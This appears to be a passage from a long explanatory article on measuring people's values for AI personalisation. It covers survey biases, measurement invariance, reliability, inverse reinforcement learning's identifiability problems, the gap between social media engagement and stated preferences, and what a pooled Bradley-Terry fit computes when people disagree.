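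The method is still fragile. Wuttke and colleagues could analyse data from only 571 of the 1,039 people they assigned to an interview. They couldn't match about a quarter of the interviews to survey answers, and many people dropped out, especially those assigned to speak rather than type. When the researchers tried a newer model, GPT-5, with instructions they had tuned for GPT-4o, the interviewer went off topic and asked too many questions, so they went back to GPT-4o.

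### Yes-saying and the use of scales

Some people tend to agree with a statement whatever it says, out of politeness or to save effort, which survey researchers call acquiescence. Schuman and Presser (1977), in *Question Wording as an Independent Variable in Survey Analysis*, studied it by giving different versions of a question to random halves of a sample. In their best-known example, 60% of one group agreed that individuals were more to blame than social conditions for crime, while 57% of another group agreed with the reverse. At least 17% of the public would evidently have agreed with both statements. When a third group had to choose between the two, 46% blamed individuals.

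The usual remedy for acquiescence is to have people choose between two statements. *Replication of Two GSS Question Form Effect Experiments* (1988) reports that switching to this format changed Americans' answers about women in politics in 1974, and generally did so again in 1982. But acquiescence isn't confined to agree–disagree questions. *The Pragmatic American* notes that it also arises when all the statements in a set point the same way. Schwartz's portraits all describe people who hold a value, so someone who tends to say yes will seem to care about every value.

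Even without yes-saying, people use rating scales differently. Suppose Marta gives honesty 6 out of 6 and averages 5 across all items, while her neighbour Tom gives honesty 5 and averages 3.5. Marta's raw score for honesty is higher, but honesty stands out more among Tom's values. Schwartz recommends correcting for each person's average, for example by subtracting it, which gives Marta 1 and Tom 1.5. The correction suits his theory, in which priorities among values guide action. But it also removes any real difference between a person who cares strongly about many things and one who cares about few.

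### Social desirability

People often give the answer that makes them look better, particularly when another person is asking. In 1993 the sociologists Kirk Hadaway, Penny Marler and Mark Chaves compared a poll on churchgoing in an Ohio county with headcounts at its churches. About 36% of Protestants said they attended in a given week, but only about 20% did. Stanley Presser and Linda Stinson later found that claims of weekly attendance fell by about a third when people filled in a form themselves instead of answering an interviewer.

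The simplest remedy is therefore to let people answer in private. An AI interviewer may help for the same reason, and *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of AI voice interviewers, lists money and sexuality among the subjects suited to them. But people may want to impress a chatbot too, or worry about who will read the transcript.

Kalton and Schuman (1982), in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, review a more elaborate remedy, randomised response. In one version, each respondent secretly tosses a coin, says yes if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. If 65% of respondents say yes, about 50 percentage points come from heads. The other 15 come from the half who answered truthfully, so the true share is about 30%. This method can estimate the share in a population but can't support models of individuals, because nobody can tell which yes answers were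 truthful.

Social pressure can also affect some people more than others. In a laboratory experiment, Hendry confronted people with a group that disagreed with their views on equality. Those who had privately expressed an inegalitarian view were more likely to change their stated view than those who had privately expressed an egalitarian one. Errors like these mostly go in the same direction, so they don't cancel out.

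### Wording and order

In a 1941 experiment by the pollster Donald Rugg, 62% of Americans said that their country should not allow public speeches against democracy, but only 46% said it should forbid them. The two policies are the same, but "forbid" sounds harsher. An earlier question can also change an answer. In 1948, 37% of Americans said their country should let in communist reporters to send back news as they saw it. The figure was 73% among people who were first asked whether the Soviet Union should let in American reporters. Most of them had just said yes, and it seemed fair to apply the same rule at home.

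Current events can also affect how people answer questions about values. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart classified people as materialist or post-materialist by asking which goals their country should put first. Schwartz cites a study where replacing the goal "fighting rising prices" with "creating more jobs" substantially changed the results. The jobs version classified more people as materialist when unemployment was high, and the prices version did when inflation was high, so the items partly measured the state of the economy.

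Researchers usually randomise the order of questions and give different wordings to random parts of the sample. The effects of order then largely average out in a population estimate, but not in a model of one person, because each person sees only one order and one wording. Any effect these have on the person's answers carries over into the model. Researchers can remedy this by asking each person about the same value in several ways.

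### Opinions and preferences formed on the spot

People sometimes answer survey questions on which they have no opinion. The political scientist Philip Converse analysed interviews in which the same Americans answered the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side two years later, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had answered at random. Converse concluded in 1964 that many people had no real opinion and made up an answer to be obliging. In a later study by George Bishop and colleagues, about a third of respondents gave a view on the "Public Affairs Act", which did not exist. Offering "don't know" as an explicit option reduces such answers, but it also lets people with mild opinions avoid the effort of stating them.

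Preferences can also depend on how people are asked about them. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed 173 students pairs of bets. In each pair, one bet offered a good chance of a small prize and the other a poor chance of a larger one. The students chose between the two bets and later put a price on each. Among the students, 127 priced the riskier bet higher in every pair where they had chosen the safer one. People seem to focus on the chance of winning when they choose and on the size of the prize when they set a price. Slovic later argued that people often construct their preferences while answering, using whatever method the question suggests.

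Such effects persist. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Database Report*, repeated 11 classic experiments of this sort on 2,058 Americans, and 10 produced the expected result twice. People took more risks when the same outcomes were presented as losses rather than gains, and demanded more to accept a risk than they would pay to avoid it.

"What Marta prefers" may not fully specify what a personal value model should estimate. If her choices disagree with the prices she gives, more answers from her will not show which reflects her true preference. The team has to say which of the two the model predicts.

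### Insensitivity to scope

Economists often measure how much people value something that has no market by asking what they would pay for it. In a 1993 study by William Desvousges and colleagues, separate groups said what they would pay to keep migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. One explanation is that people picture a single oil-soaked bird and put a price on how they feel about it, however many birds they are asked about.

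One weakness of the experiment is that respondents also read that these birds made up "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the population, so the three cases may have seemed equally minor. Other studies have found that people pay more for larger quantities, though often by less than economists would expect. Asking one person about several quantities makes the answers more sensitive to scope, but this may be partly because people notice the numbers and try to be consistent. Anyone who asks how many people a policy should help, or how much harm is acceptable, should vary the quantity and check that the answers respond to it.

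### Why equal scores need not mean equal values

Two countries can have the same average score for conformity and differ in how much their people value it. A simple model of an answer shows why:

answer = a + b × value + noise

b is how much the answer to the item changes with the value, and a is the answer an average person in the reference country would give when the value is at zero. If a translation makes a portrait sound milder, more people will say it resembles them, and a will be higher. Suppose a is half a point higher in Portugal than in Poland and b is 1 in both. If the average scores are equal, Poles value conformity half a point more than the Portuguese do.

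Measurement invariance means that an instrument works the same way in different groups. Researchers test for it in steps, first checking that the same items go together in every country. Next they force the loadings (b) to be equal across countries and see whether the model fits the data much worse. If it doesn't, they can compare relationships, such as whether religious people value tradition more. Finally they force the intercepts (a) to be equal as well. They can compare averages only if the fit again doesn't get much worse. A common rule is that the comparative fit index, which runs from 0 to 1, should not fall by more than 0.01 when either constraint is added.

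In 2008 Eldad Davidov, Peter Schmidt and Schwartz tested the 21-portrait questionnaire in 20 countries. The slopes relating people's values to their answers (b) were equal across countries, but the intercepts (a) were not, so it was not safe to compare average values across all 20. They could also separate only seven values instead of ten. Knoppen (2009) notes in *Schwartz's Theory of Human Values* that other early tests of this type had also separated the ten values poorly. Schwartz prefers to map the items so that related ones lie close together. By that more lenient method, the ten values were distinct in 79% of 71 samples.

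When full invariance fails, researchers can look for a few items that work the same way across countries, or compare only the countries where it holds. They can also measure how people use the scale by having everyone rate the same fictional characters. The political scientist Gary King and colleagues did this in China and Mexico with a question about how much say people have in government. Chinese respondents rated their own say higher than Mexican respondents did, but over 40% of the Chinese respondents placed themselves below a character who had almost no say. Adjusting for how respondents rated the characters reversed the order of the two countries.

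### Seeing different values in the same text

People also disagree about which values a text expresses. In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) had 1,079 Americans rate social media posts on Schwartz's 19 values. Each person rated 30 posts after some training and a short test. Everyone who rated a post about invisible disabilities saw concern for others in it and nobody saw tradition, but they disagreed about humility. Across all posts, the average rank correlation between two people's ratings was only 0.20. That figure understates their agreement, because most posts express few values and small differences among low ratings can change the rankings.

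Some of the disagreement follows from the raters' own values. For 8 of the 19 values, including achievement and personal security, people who held the value more strongly were more likely to see it in a post. Epstein and colleagues also trained a model to predict each person's ratings, using 25 extra ratings from that person. Its predictions correlated 0.33 with people's ratings, compared with 0.29 for a model of the consensus. The gap suggests that individuals differ from the consensus in consistent ways, though some of it may arise because the personal model was trained on more posts.

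If Marta and Tom both pick a gentle comment, she may see it as kind and he may see it as polite. A model that labels the comment "kind" and credits both with valuing kindness will then be wrong about Tom. Researchers can guard against this by asking people which comment they prefer and what they see in it.

### Test–retest reliability and the ceiling it sets

Schwartz reports two studies in which students completed the portrait questionnaire twice. In Israel, students retook it after two weeks, and the correlations between the first and second scores ranged from 0.66 for self-direction to 0.88 for security. In Germany, students retook it after six weeks, and the correlations ranged from 0.62 to 0.82. The German correlations are mostly lower, but the studies differed in both country and interval, so the difference doesn't show how fast values change.

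If each answer is a stable value plus random noise, then reliability is the share of the variation in answers that comes from the stable value. The best correlation a model can reach is

highest correlation with one answer = √reliability

If answers have a reliability of 0.7, a model that predicts everyone's stable value exactly will correlate about 0.84 with a single set of answers. People's own earlier answers correlate only 0.7 with their later ones, because both sets are noisy. Averaging four separate answers from each person would raise the reliability to 0.90 and the model's correlation with the averaged answers to 0.95.

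The formula assumes that the noise is fresh each time. A habit such as yes-saying repeats itself, so it raises reliability without adding validity.

Toubia and colleagues asked people 88 of the same questions again, in most cases two to four weeks later, and measured how close each person's two answers were as a share of the scale. The average was 81.7%, compared with 59.2% for random guessing. This figure measures agreement between answers, so it doesn't mean that the reliability was 0.817. For example, if everyone answers a yes-or-no question at random with a 95% chance of saying yes, their answers in two rounds will match 90.5% of the time, but the reliability will be zero because people don't differ in any lasting way.

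If people answer the same questions only twice, we can't distinguish noise from real changes of mind. A third round helps because noise lowers the correlation between every pair of rounds equally, while real changes accumulate. Suppose answers correlate 0.60 between January and June, 0.60 between June and December, and 0.48 between January and December. If noise alone explained the first two correlations, the third would also be 0.60. Assuming reliability stayed constant, we can estimate it by multiplying the first two correlations and dividing by the third, which gives 0.75. Real change accounts for the rest of the decline.

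The answers in Converse's panel looked more like noise, since those given four years apart agreed about as well as those given two years apart. He took this as evidence that many people had no opinions. In 1975 the political scientist Christopher Achen argued that people with stable opinions would produce the same pattern if the questions were vague. Both explanations fit the correlations, but if Converse was right, surveys need to let people say they have no opinion, whereas if Achen was right, the questions need rewriting.

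### Other ways of asking

Forced choice, in which people pick or rank options, deals with yes-saying and differences in scale use. It also reduces social desirability bias if the options sound equally good. But it shows only relative priorities. If Tom ranks honesty above kindness, he might care a lot about both or very little about either, and he has no way to show that he is indifferent.

A choice experiment presents options that differ in several features at once. Marta might choose between pairs of comments that vary in frankness, length and warmth, and a statistical model would estimate how much each feature matters to her. This reveals trade-offs that people may not be able to describe. In 2015, Jens Hainmueller and colleagues tested the method against real votes in Swiss towns, where residents had once decided by secret ballot which immigrants could become citizens. When survey respondents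 chose between pairs of imaginary applicants, the estimated effects of the applicants' traits were on average within about 2 percentage points of those in the votes. However, researchers have to know beforehand which features matter, and respondents tire of long series of choices.

A vignette is a short description of a concrete situation. People may interpret "honesty" differently, but a vignette lets them all answer about the same case, such as whether a doctor should tell a frightened patient the odds. Someone's answer about the doctor may not apply to a friend or a chatbot, so a study needs many vignettes to infer that person's values.

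In deliberation, people read balanced material, question experts and discuss the issue before they answer, which is the best way to avoid opinions formed on the spot. In 2019 the political scientist James Fishkin and colleagues gathered about 500 American voters for a weekend of deliberation. Among the Republicans, support for making undocumented immigrants leave before they could apply to return fell from 79% to 40%. They apparently did change their minds, but the result describes what people think after a weekend of discussion, which most of the public never has. Deliberation is also expensive, and the choice of material or the mood of a group can affect the outcome. It suits a team that wants to estimate what people would approve of on reflection, but it would mislead a team trying to predict what they will click on tomorrow.

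### How well stated values predict behaviour

Circumstances can keep people from acting on a value they hold. In a 1973 experiment by John Darley and Daniel Batson, students training for the ministry came across a man slumped in a doorway. Some were on their way to give a talk on the parable of the Good Samaritan. Of the students with time to spare, 63% offered help, compared with 10% of those who were late for an appointment. The researchers had chosen at random which students to hurry, so the hurried students are unlikely to have valued kindness much less than the others.

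Even so, what people say about themselves predicts what they do. In 1995 the psychologist Stephen Kraus reviewed 88 studies and found an average correlation of 0.38 between attitudes and later behaviour. This means that a person whose attitude is above the median has roughly a 62% chance of being above the median in the matching behaviour. Schwartz found similar links for values. Israeli economics students gave more importance to power and achievement than humanities students did, and valuing tradition correlated 0.48 with being religious. Wuttke and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which AI interviews predicted what people did six months later.

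People's answers predict their behaviour better when the question closely matches that behaviour. In a 1979 study, Andrew Davidson and James Jaccard asked women about contraception and recorded two years later whether they had used the pill. The women's attitude to birth control in general correlated only 0.08 with using the pill, while their attitude to using the pill in the next two years correlated 0.57. A broad value probably predicts a pattern across many situations better than it predicts any one act. To predict which comment Marta will choose, a team should therefore ask how she feels about blunt criticism of her own writing, and use her answers about honesty for cases that its specific questions don't cover.

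## Inferring values from behaviour

Surveys take up people's time, and the answers have the biases just described. Records of behaviour are easier to collect and far more plentiful. A video service may have recorded thousands of a subscriber's choices without asking her anything.

The argument for inferring people's wants from records of their behaviour comes from economics. In Samuelson's theory of revealed preference, a shopper who buys apples when she could have had pears for the same money reveals that she prefers apples. If she buys pears the next day at the same prices, she has changed her mind, hardly cares, or isn't choosing consistently. The theory assumes that people choose what they most want from the options they have.

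*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) accepts that it is often a good approximation to assume that people's behaviour shows what they want. But it points out that people who fail at something they could have achieved, such as a chess player who overlooks a checkmate, did not necessarily want to fail.

Inverse reinforcement learning extends the idea to sequences of actions. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program receives rewards and learns how to act. In the inverse problem, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formalised in 2000, the program infers from a person's actions the reward she seems to be pursuing. Its inputs include the situations she can be in, the actions open to her, and where each action tends to lead. It also needs a discount factor, which sets how much a later reward counts compared with an immediate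 one, and a behavioural model, an assumption about how people act on their rewards.

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the three usual behavioural models. Under optimality, people always take the best action. Under Boltzmann rationality, they take better actions more often, so that

P(action) is proportional to exp(b × Q)

where Q is the total reward a person can expect if she takes the action and chooses well afterwards. With only two options, this is the Bradley–Terry formula, and b has the same meaning. The third model, maximum causal entropy, has people pursue reward while also keeping their actions varied.

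Inferring the true reward matters a great deal if the aim is to learn what someone values, but not if it is only to imitate her.

### Many explanations for the same behaviour

Two kinds of ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning are fairly harmless. Doubling every reward doesn't change which actions are best, and researchers can often tell apart reward functions that fit equally well in one setting by observing the person in other settings. Armstrong and Mindermann identify a worse kind, which arises when researchers don't know how rational the person is.

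A person's behaviour can be modelled as the result of a reward, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes all her biases and limits. An observer sees only the actions and has to infer both. Any reward can fit, because some planner would turn it into the observed behaviour. Whatever a system then does on her behalf, its actions will be at least half as bad as the worst it could have done when judged by some reward that fits her behaviour.

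Scientists usually deal with such a surplus of explanations by preferring the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce the explanation. Anyone who has a planner and a reward can run one on the other and get the behaviour, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. They then build three absurd pairs by adding only a few lines to a description of the behaviour:

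- The person is perfectly rational, and her reward is 1 for doing exactly what she does and 0 for anything else.
- The person is perfectly anti-rational, always choosing what she likes least, and her reward is the negative of the one above.
- The person wants nothing, and her planner is a list of what she does in each situation.

These pairs are therefore about as simple as an explanation can be. A sensible explanation is probably longer, because it has to state how strong each bias is and when it applies. In one experiment, for instance, irrelevant numbers changed what people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Even if a sensible pair were the simplest, flipping the sign of both its planner and its reward would give a pair almost as short with the opposite values.

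Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that sensible explanations are longer, but their case for this is mostly qualitative. The results also assume a reasonable programming language, since somebody could invent one in which the sensible explanation takes a single character. But more data would not weaken the results, because the observer in the proofs already knows everything the person would do.

Marta's neighbour Tom takes cake after dinner on 8 evenings out of 10 and fruit on the other two. Three different accounts of his values predict these choices equally well. With b set to 1, the Bradley–Terry formula gives a utility gap of ln(8/2), or 1.39, in favour of cake. With b set to −1, the gap is −1.39, which means Tom prefers fruit but usually chooses cake by mistake. The third account is that Tom cares about neither and eats cake four times in five.

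Most people would dismiss the last two explanations, but impulse is a more plausible one. If the sight of the cake adds 2 to its pull without making Tom value it more, then the difference in value to him between having the cake and not having it is 1.39 − 2, or −0.61. He would rather not have the cake, and without the impulse he would take it on about 35% of evenings. The data fit equally well with or without an impulse, so even seeing him take the cake on 800 evenings out of 1,000 would not help to decide between the two accounts.

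A researcher might ask Tom to order dessert in the morning, when no cake is in sight. If he then orders cake on 35% of days, the impulse account looks better. But this assumes that the morning choice shows what he really wants, and Tom could reply that in the morning he forgets how nice cake is. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because they cannot be derived from observation. People judge one another's wants and mistakes all the time, and often agree, so they must share many of these assumptions.

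People don't share all their standards for what counts as a mistake. In a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, people disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A team that models a whole population has to decide whether one definition of a mistake applies to everyone in it.

### How errors in the assumed model spread

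Every behavioural model is somewhat wrong about people, so it matters how much those errors distort the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate proved in 2022 that the optimality model tolerates no error. The Boltzmann model can still identify the best course of action, whatever the pattern of the person's mistakes, as long as she takes the best action in each situation more often than any other. Tom doesn't meet this condition if he chooses cake on impulse. To rank every possible course of action correctly, the Boltzmann model can have the wrong value of b, but everything else in it must be right.

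*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures how large the errors can get. The distance between two rewards is 0 when they rank all ways of behaving identically, about 0.5 when they are unrelated, and 1 when they rank them in opposite orders.

One theorem shows that if similar rewards always lead to similar behaviour, as they do under Boltzmann rationality, even a tiny error in the observed behaviour can make the inferred reward nearly the opposite of the true one. For example, someone who barely prefers cake to fruit behaves almost exactly like someone who barely prefers fruit. This seems tolerable, since someone so close to indifferent loses little from the mistake.

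The theorem about discounting is more troubling, because it shows that even a small error in the assumed discount rate can make the inferred reward arbitrarily wrong. Suppose Tom can go straight to bed or watch a video first. A team could take any reward that fits his behaviour, add 95 points for starting the video and subtract 100 from the step after it. If Tom values a reward one step away at 95% of an immediate one, the two changes cancel (0.95 × 100 = 95), so a team that assumes 95% can't tell the altered reward from the original. But if Tom's real figure is 90%, the altered reward makes the video 5 points more attractive than the original does (95 − 90), so at least one of them is wrong. Larger changes in the same ratio widen this gap without limit. Published estimates of how people discount the future vary widely. A similar theorem applies to mistaken assumptions about where actions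 lead.

These are worst-case results, so a single pair of rewards is enough to break the guarantee. An algorithm limited to simple rewards might never produce a bonus of 95 followed by a penalty of 100. Skalse and Abate accept that limiting the candidates could avoid the problem, provided the true reward is still among them. A one-off choice between two chatbot replies involves no discounting, so this theorem applies mainly to behaviour over time, such as viewing histories.

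*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) gives a more hopeful result. Under certain conditions, the error in the inferred reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the behavioural model, so better models of people reliably lead to better inferences. Skalse and Abate object that one of these conditions is opaque and that nobody has shown it to hold in typical cases.

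In the simulations in *Human irrationality* (2021), treating a systematic bias as random noise made the inferences far worse. Assuming the right type of bias with the wrong strength was often much better than assuming none. Tom's case shows the same pattern. If the impulse is 2 and a team guesses 1.5, the team estimates the gap at −0.11 and correctly concludes that he would rather have fruit. If the team ignores impulse, it estimates the gap at 1.39 and wrongly concludes the opposite.

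### What people click on and what they say they want

Evidence from outside the laboratory comes mostly from social media, where companies rank posts by how likely each user is to engage with them. In April 2023, Twitter's ranking used predictions of ten types of engagement, including replying to a tweet and lingering on it for at least two minutes. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested whether ranking by engagement gave people what they said they wanted. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed. They mixed the two sets and asked each person, for every tweet, whether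 they wanted to see more like it.

Overall, people rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they rated its political tweets lower than the chronological feed's political tweets, by 0.18 standard deviations. The algorithm's political tweets also expressed much more anger (0.75 standard deviations). Twitter's internal experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm. Engagement was therefore a fair guide to what people wanted in general but a poor one for politics, where a model of someone's values most needs to be right. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole.

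Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, directly compared the feed on the same platform, by then called X, with people's values. They collected feeds from 715 American users in autumn 2024 and had a language model label the posts with Schwartz's 19 values. The values that people ranked highly tended to be common in posts from the accounts they followed, with an average correlation of 0.30, but the correlation between people's values and those the algorithm promoted was −0.15. This second correlation was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans, though it was slightly positive for Republicans in a repeat of the study.

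How well behaviour matched stated values depended on the type of action:

| Correlation with stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Reposting | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Liking | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Replying | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People often reply to a post because they object to it. Yet X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suspect a loop in which people argue with posts they dislike and the algorithm shows them more of the same, but they did not test this. The table covers only 961 actions by 149 people. Even so, a team inferring values from behaviour should weight actions differently, and a repost is probably much better evidence than a reply.

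*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) reports interviews with 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but engaged with posts from unreliable sources. The participants mostly blamed the ranking, which they thought put engagement before quality. The study can't show how common this gap is, because it excluded people who didn't have one.

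What people say about a post is also an imperfect guide to their values. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (2026) describes a study in which people often found the most engaging posts interesting, insightful and of high quality, even though these posts were more likely to leave them with polarised and inaccurate beliefs. A person who values accuracy could therefore engage with such a post and rate it highly, and a model that inferred her values from either signal would get them wrong.

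### Choosing only from what was shown

People can only click on what a system offers them. Suppose an app shows Marta 90 gossip videos and 10 science videos, and she watches 45 of the gossip videos and 8 of the science videos. A count of her views suggests that she much prefers gossip, but she watched 80% of the science videos she was shown and only 50% of the gossip videos. A team can't calculate these percentages without a record of what the app showed her, and many datasets contain only clicks. Even with a full record, the team can't tell from her clicks whether she would have watched history videos if the app never offered any.

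Skalse and Abate cite work by Rachel Freedman and colleagues which found that wrong assumptions about the available options are sometimes catastrophic for inferring a reward. If Tom had no fruit in the house on those eight evenings, we can infer almost nothing from his eating cake.

The same limit applies to studies that ask people what they want. Milli and colleagues also built a feed for each user from the ten tweets that the user rated highest. It contained less anger and less hostility between parties, but mostly because it left out tweets from the other side. They had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, and the engagement algorithm had selected roughly half of them. Users might have welcomed civil tweets from their opponents if the pool had held more of them. The best remedy is to show everyone some options picked at random, so that each kind of content has a known chance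 of appearing. This reduces engagement somewhat, and researchers without access to the platform can do it only in their own experiments.

### When the system changes the preferences it measures

A feed can also change what people want. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned American users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. 4,965 users finished the study. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm changed several opinions. For example, 25% of those who switched called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed. Those who switched also gave more priority to issues such as immigration and crime, and 12% of them followed at least one conservative account,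 compared with 8% of those who stayed.

Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues think this is partly because people keep following the accounts they found through it. Party identification and hostility between parties didn't change in either direction, and the study did not measure basic values. The study shows that a few weeks of a ranking system can change people's opinions on current issues, and many personal value models would have to predict such opinions.

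It also complicates the studies above, because both treat the accounts people follow as deliberate choices, but some of those follows resulted from the algorithm. Milli and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their audit.

When Marta's behaviour changes after a month on a platform, the platform may have learned what she likes or may have changed it, and her clicks are consistent with both explanations. A comparison group that doesn't use the platform can show whether the platform changed people on average, but not whether it changed Marta. The comparison also can't settle whether the model should predict Marta's behaviour as it was before the change or as it is now. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest treating a system as manipulative if it pushes people into situations where they act badly by the standard of their own reward. This definition is sensible, but a team can apply it only if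 it already knows the reward.

### Ways of correcting for these problems

One option is to make an explicit assumption about how people go wrong and infer their values under it. Owain Evans and colleagues have built models that estimate a person's preferences and specific biases, such as short-sightedness, at the same time. Others have allowed for attitudes to risk. Researchers have also tried to learn the behavioural model from data in a separate step, but Skalse and Abate (2024) report in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this met significant practical difficulties. The approach assumes that the team has identified the right type of bias and that it really is a bias. If Tom enjoys cake more when he has been looking at it, subtracting 2 for impulse removes part of what he values.

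A second option is to combine behaviour with stated preferences. Milli and colleagues describe a method that counts passive engagement only as far as it agrees with, and helps to predict, what users say they want. Another method measures whether people come back to a platform, on the theory that returning reflects a more considered judgement than lingering on a post. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) reorders the posts an engagement algorithm has chosen for a person by the values she ranks highest in a questionnaire.

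Combining the two kinds of data assumes that people's statements are wrong in different ways from their behaviour, and that someone knows roughly how wrong the statements are. Tom might say that he wants cake on 4 evenings out of 10. Taken at face value, his answer means that the gap between how much he values cake and fruit is ln(4/6), or −0.41, and that the impulse is 1.79. But if his answer lowers the gap by 0.5 because he wants to seem more disciplined than he is, the true gap is 0.09 and the impulse is 1.29, so he values cake and fruit almost equally. Neither his answer nor his behaviour shows how large this distortion is.

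How people are asked also affects how useful their statements are. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), some participants described what they wanted from a feed in an interview, and others went through a structured manual process. Those interviewed preferred the resulting feed 48% of the time and a baseline 29% of the time. In the other group, the figures were 33% and 28%, too close to show a real preference.

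The remaining option is to have people review their own choices. *Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) presents a browser extension that prompts people to do this while they watch YouTube Shorts, a feed of brief videos. If someone watches several video game clips and then marks one as disliked, Compass prompts them to say whether they want to avoid such clips. It also shows people summaries of what they have been watching and adjusts the feed to fit their answers. In a 10-day trial, some participants used the full version, and others used a version in which they had to state and update their preferences without prompts. Participants who received prompts revised their preferences 11.5 times on average, compared with 0.14 times for the others. Videos they wanted to see made up 49% of their feeds, compared with 20% for the others.

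Only 15 people took part, and the versions differed in more than their prompts. In one, the extension automatically simulated views and likes to steer YouTube, while the other participants had to start this by hand. Barua and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in the feeds to this automation. The method also assumes that a person's later judgement should override what she did at the time, and that the question didn't influence her answer. But "Do you want to avoid video games?" is a leading question for anyone who feels slightly guilty about playing them.

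A research team can use the same idea without changing anybody's feed. It can draw a random sample of a person's recorded choices, including some she would probably defend, and ask in neutral words whether she would make each one again. If Marta would not repeat 40% of her late-night viewing and 5% of her reposts, the team learns that it can trust her reposts more than her viewing history, and roughly how much to correct the viewing history.

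## How many judgements each person must give

The number of comparisons a team needs from each person depends on what it wants to estimate. To learn how often a population would pick a frank comment over a gentle one, a team can ask each person once and count the answers. To learn which comment gives people more utility on average, it has to ask the same people several times, because a single choice shows which comment a person picked but not how strongly they preferred it. Most developers instead collect a few judgements per person on many different replies, pool them all and fit one Bradley–Terry model.

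### What a pooled fit computes

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when people disagree, this fit ranks the options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average share of wins against the others. They assumed unlimited data in which people compare every pair equally often.

This is because the fit adjusts the scores until each option's predicted total wins equal its actual total. All the options face the same rivals, and an option's predicted wins rise with its score, so an option with more wins gets a higher score regardless of which rivals it beat.

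Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, give an example with five people and three colours. Two people rank them red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green. If everyone compares every pair, red wins 7 comparisons (2 against blue and 5 against green), blue wins 6 and green wins 2. Red therefore gets the highest score, although three of the five prefer blue to red. The fitted scores get every pair wrong in order to get the totals right:

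| | Actual share | Share the fit predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Red beats blue | 40% | 58% |
| Red beats green | 100% | 82% |
| Blue beats green | 60% | 78% |

Without green, blue would beat red by 3 to 2. Blue would also come out ahead if green were shown less than half as often as each of the other colours, so the result depends on which options the researchers happened to show, and how often. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) checked how often this could happen with real opinions. They estimated the utilities of Republicans, Democrats and others from their answers to 1,519 Pew survey questions, then varied how often each answer option would appear in comparisons. The Borda ranking changed for 306 questions, and the top option changed for 136.

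Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that people can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If two of blue's three supporters falsely claimed to prefer green to red, red would drop to 5 wins and blue would come first with 6.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues think blue should win because a majority wants it. But red is everyone's first or second choice, so it may well be the better compromise. If each person's utility is 1 for their first choice, 0.5 for their second and 0 for their third, red averages 0.7 and blue 0.6. If blue's supporters give red only 0.1, red's average falls to 0.46, below blue's 0.6. The five rankings are the same in both cases, so we can't tell from them which colour has the higher average utility.

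Siththaranjan and colleagues find that the pooled fit does rank options by average utility when people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every option. In their example of a failure, a chatbot advises high school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on the pooled feedback therefore teaches the chatbot to leave the grant out. Most students have slightly less to read as a result, but a few may lose their chance of affording college.

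### Why one comparison per person is not enough

Suppose 60% of people favour comment A by 0.2 and 40% favour comment B by 0.4, on a utility scale from 0 to 1. Let b, which measures how closely choices follow utilities, be 10 for everyone. Someone in the larger group then picks A 88.1% of the time, and someone in the smaller group picks it 1.8% of the time. A therefore wins 0.6 × 88.1% + 0.4 × 1.8%, or 53.6% of comparisons. Yet A's average utility is 0.04 lower than B's, since 0.6 × 0.2 − 0.4 × 0.4 = −0.04.

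The mismatch arises because the Bradley–Terry curve flattens as preferences get stronger. Doubling a strong preference barely changes how often a person acts on it, so strong preferences affect the win rate less than they affect the average.

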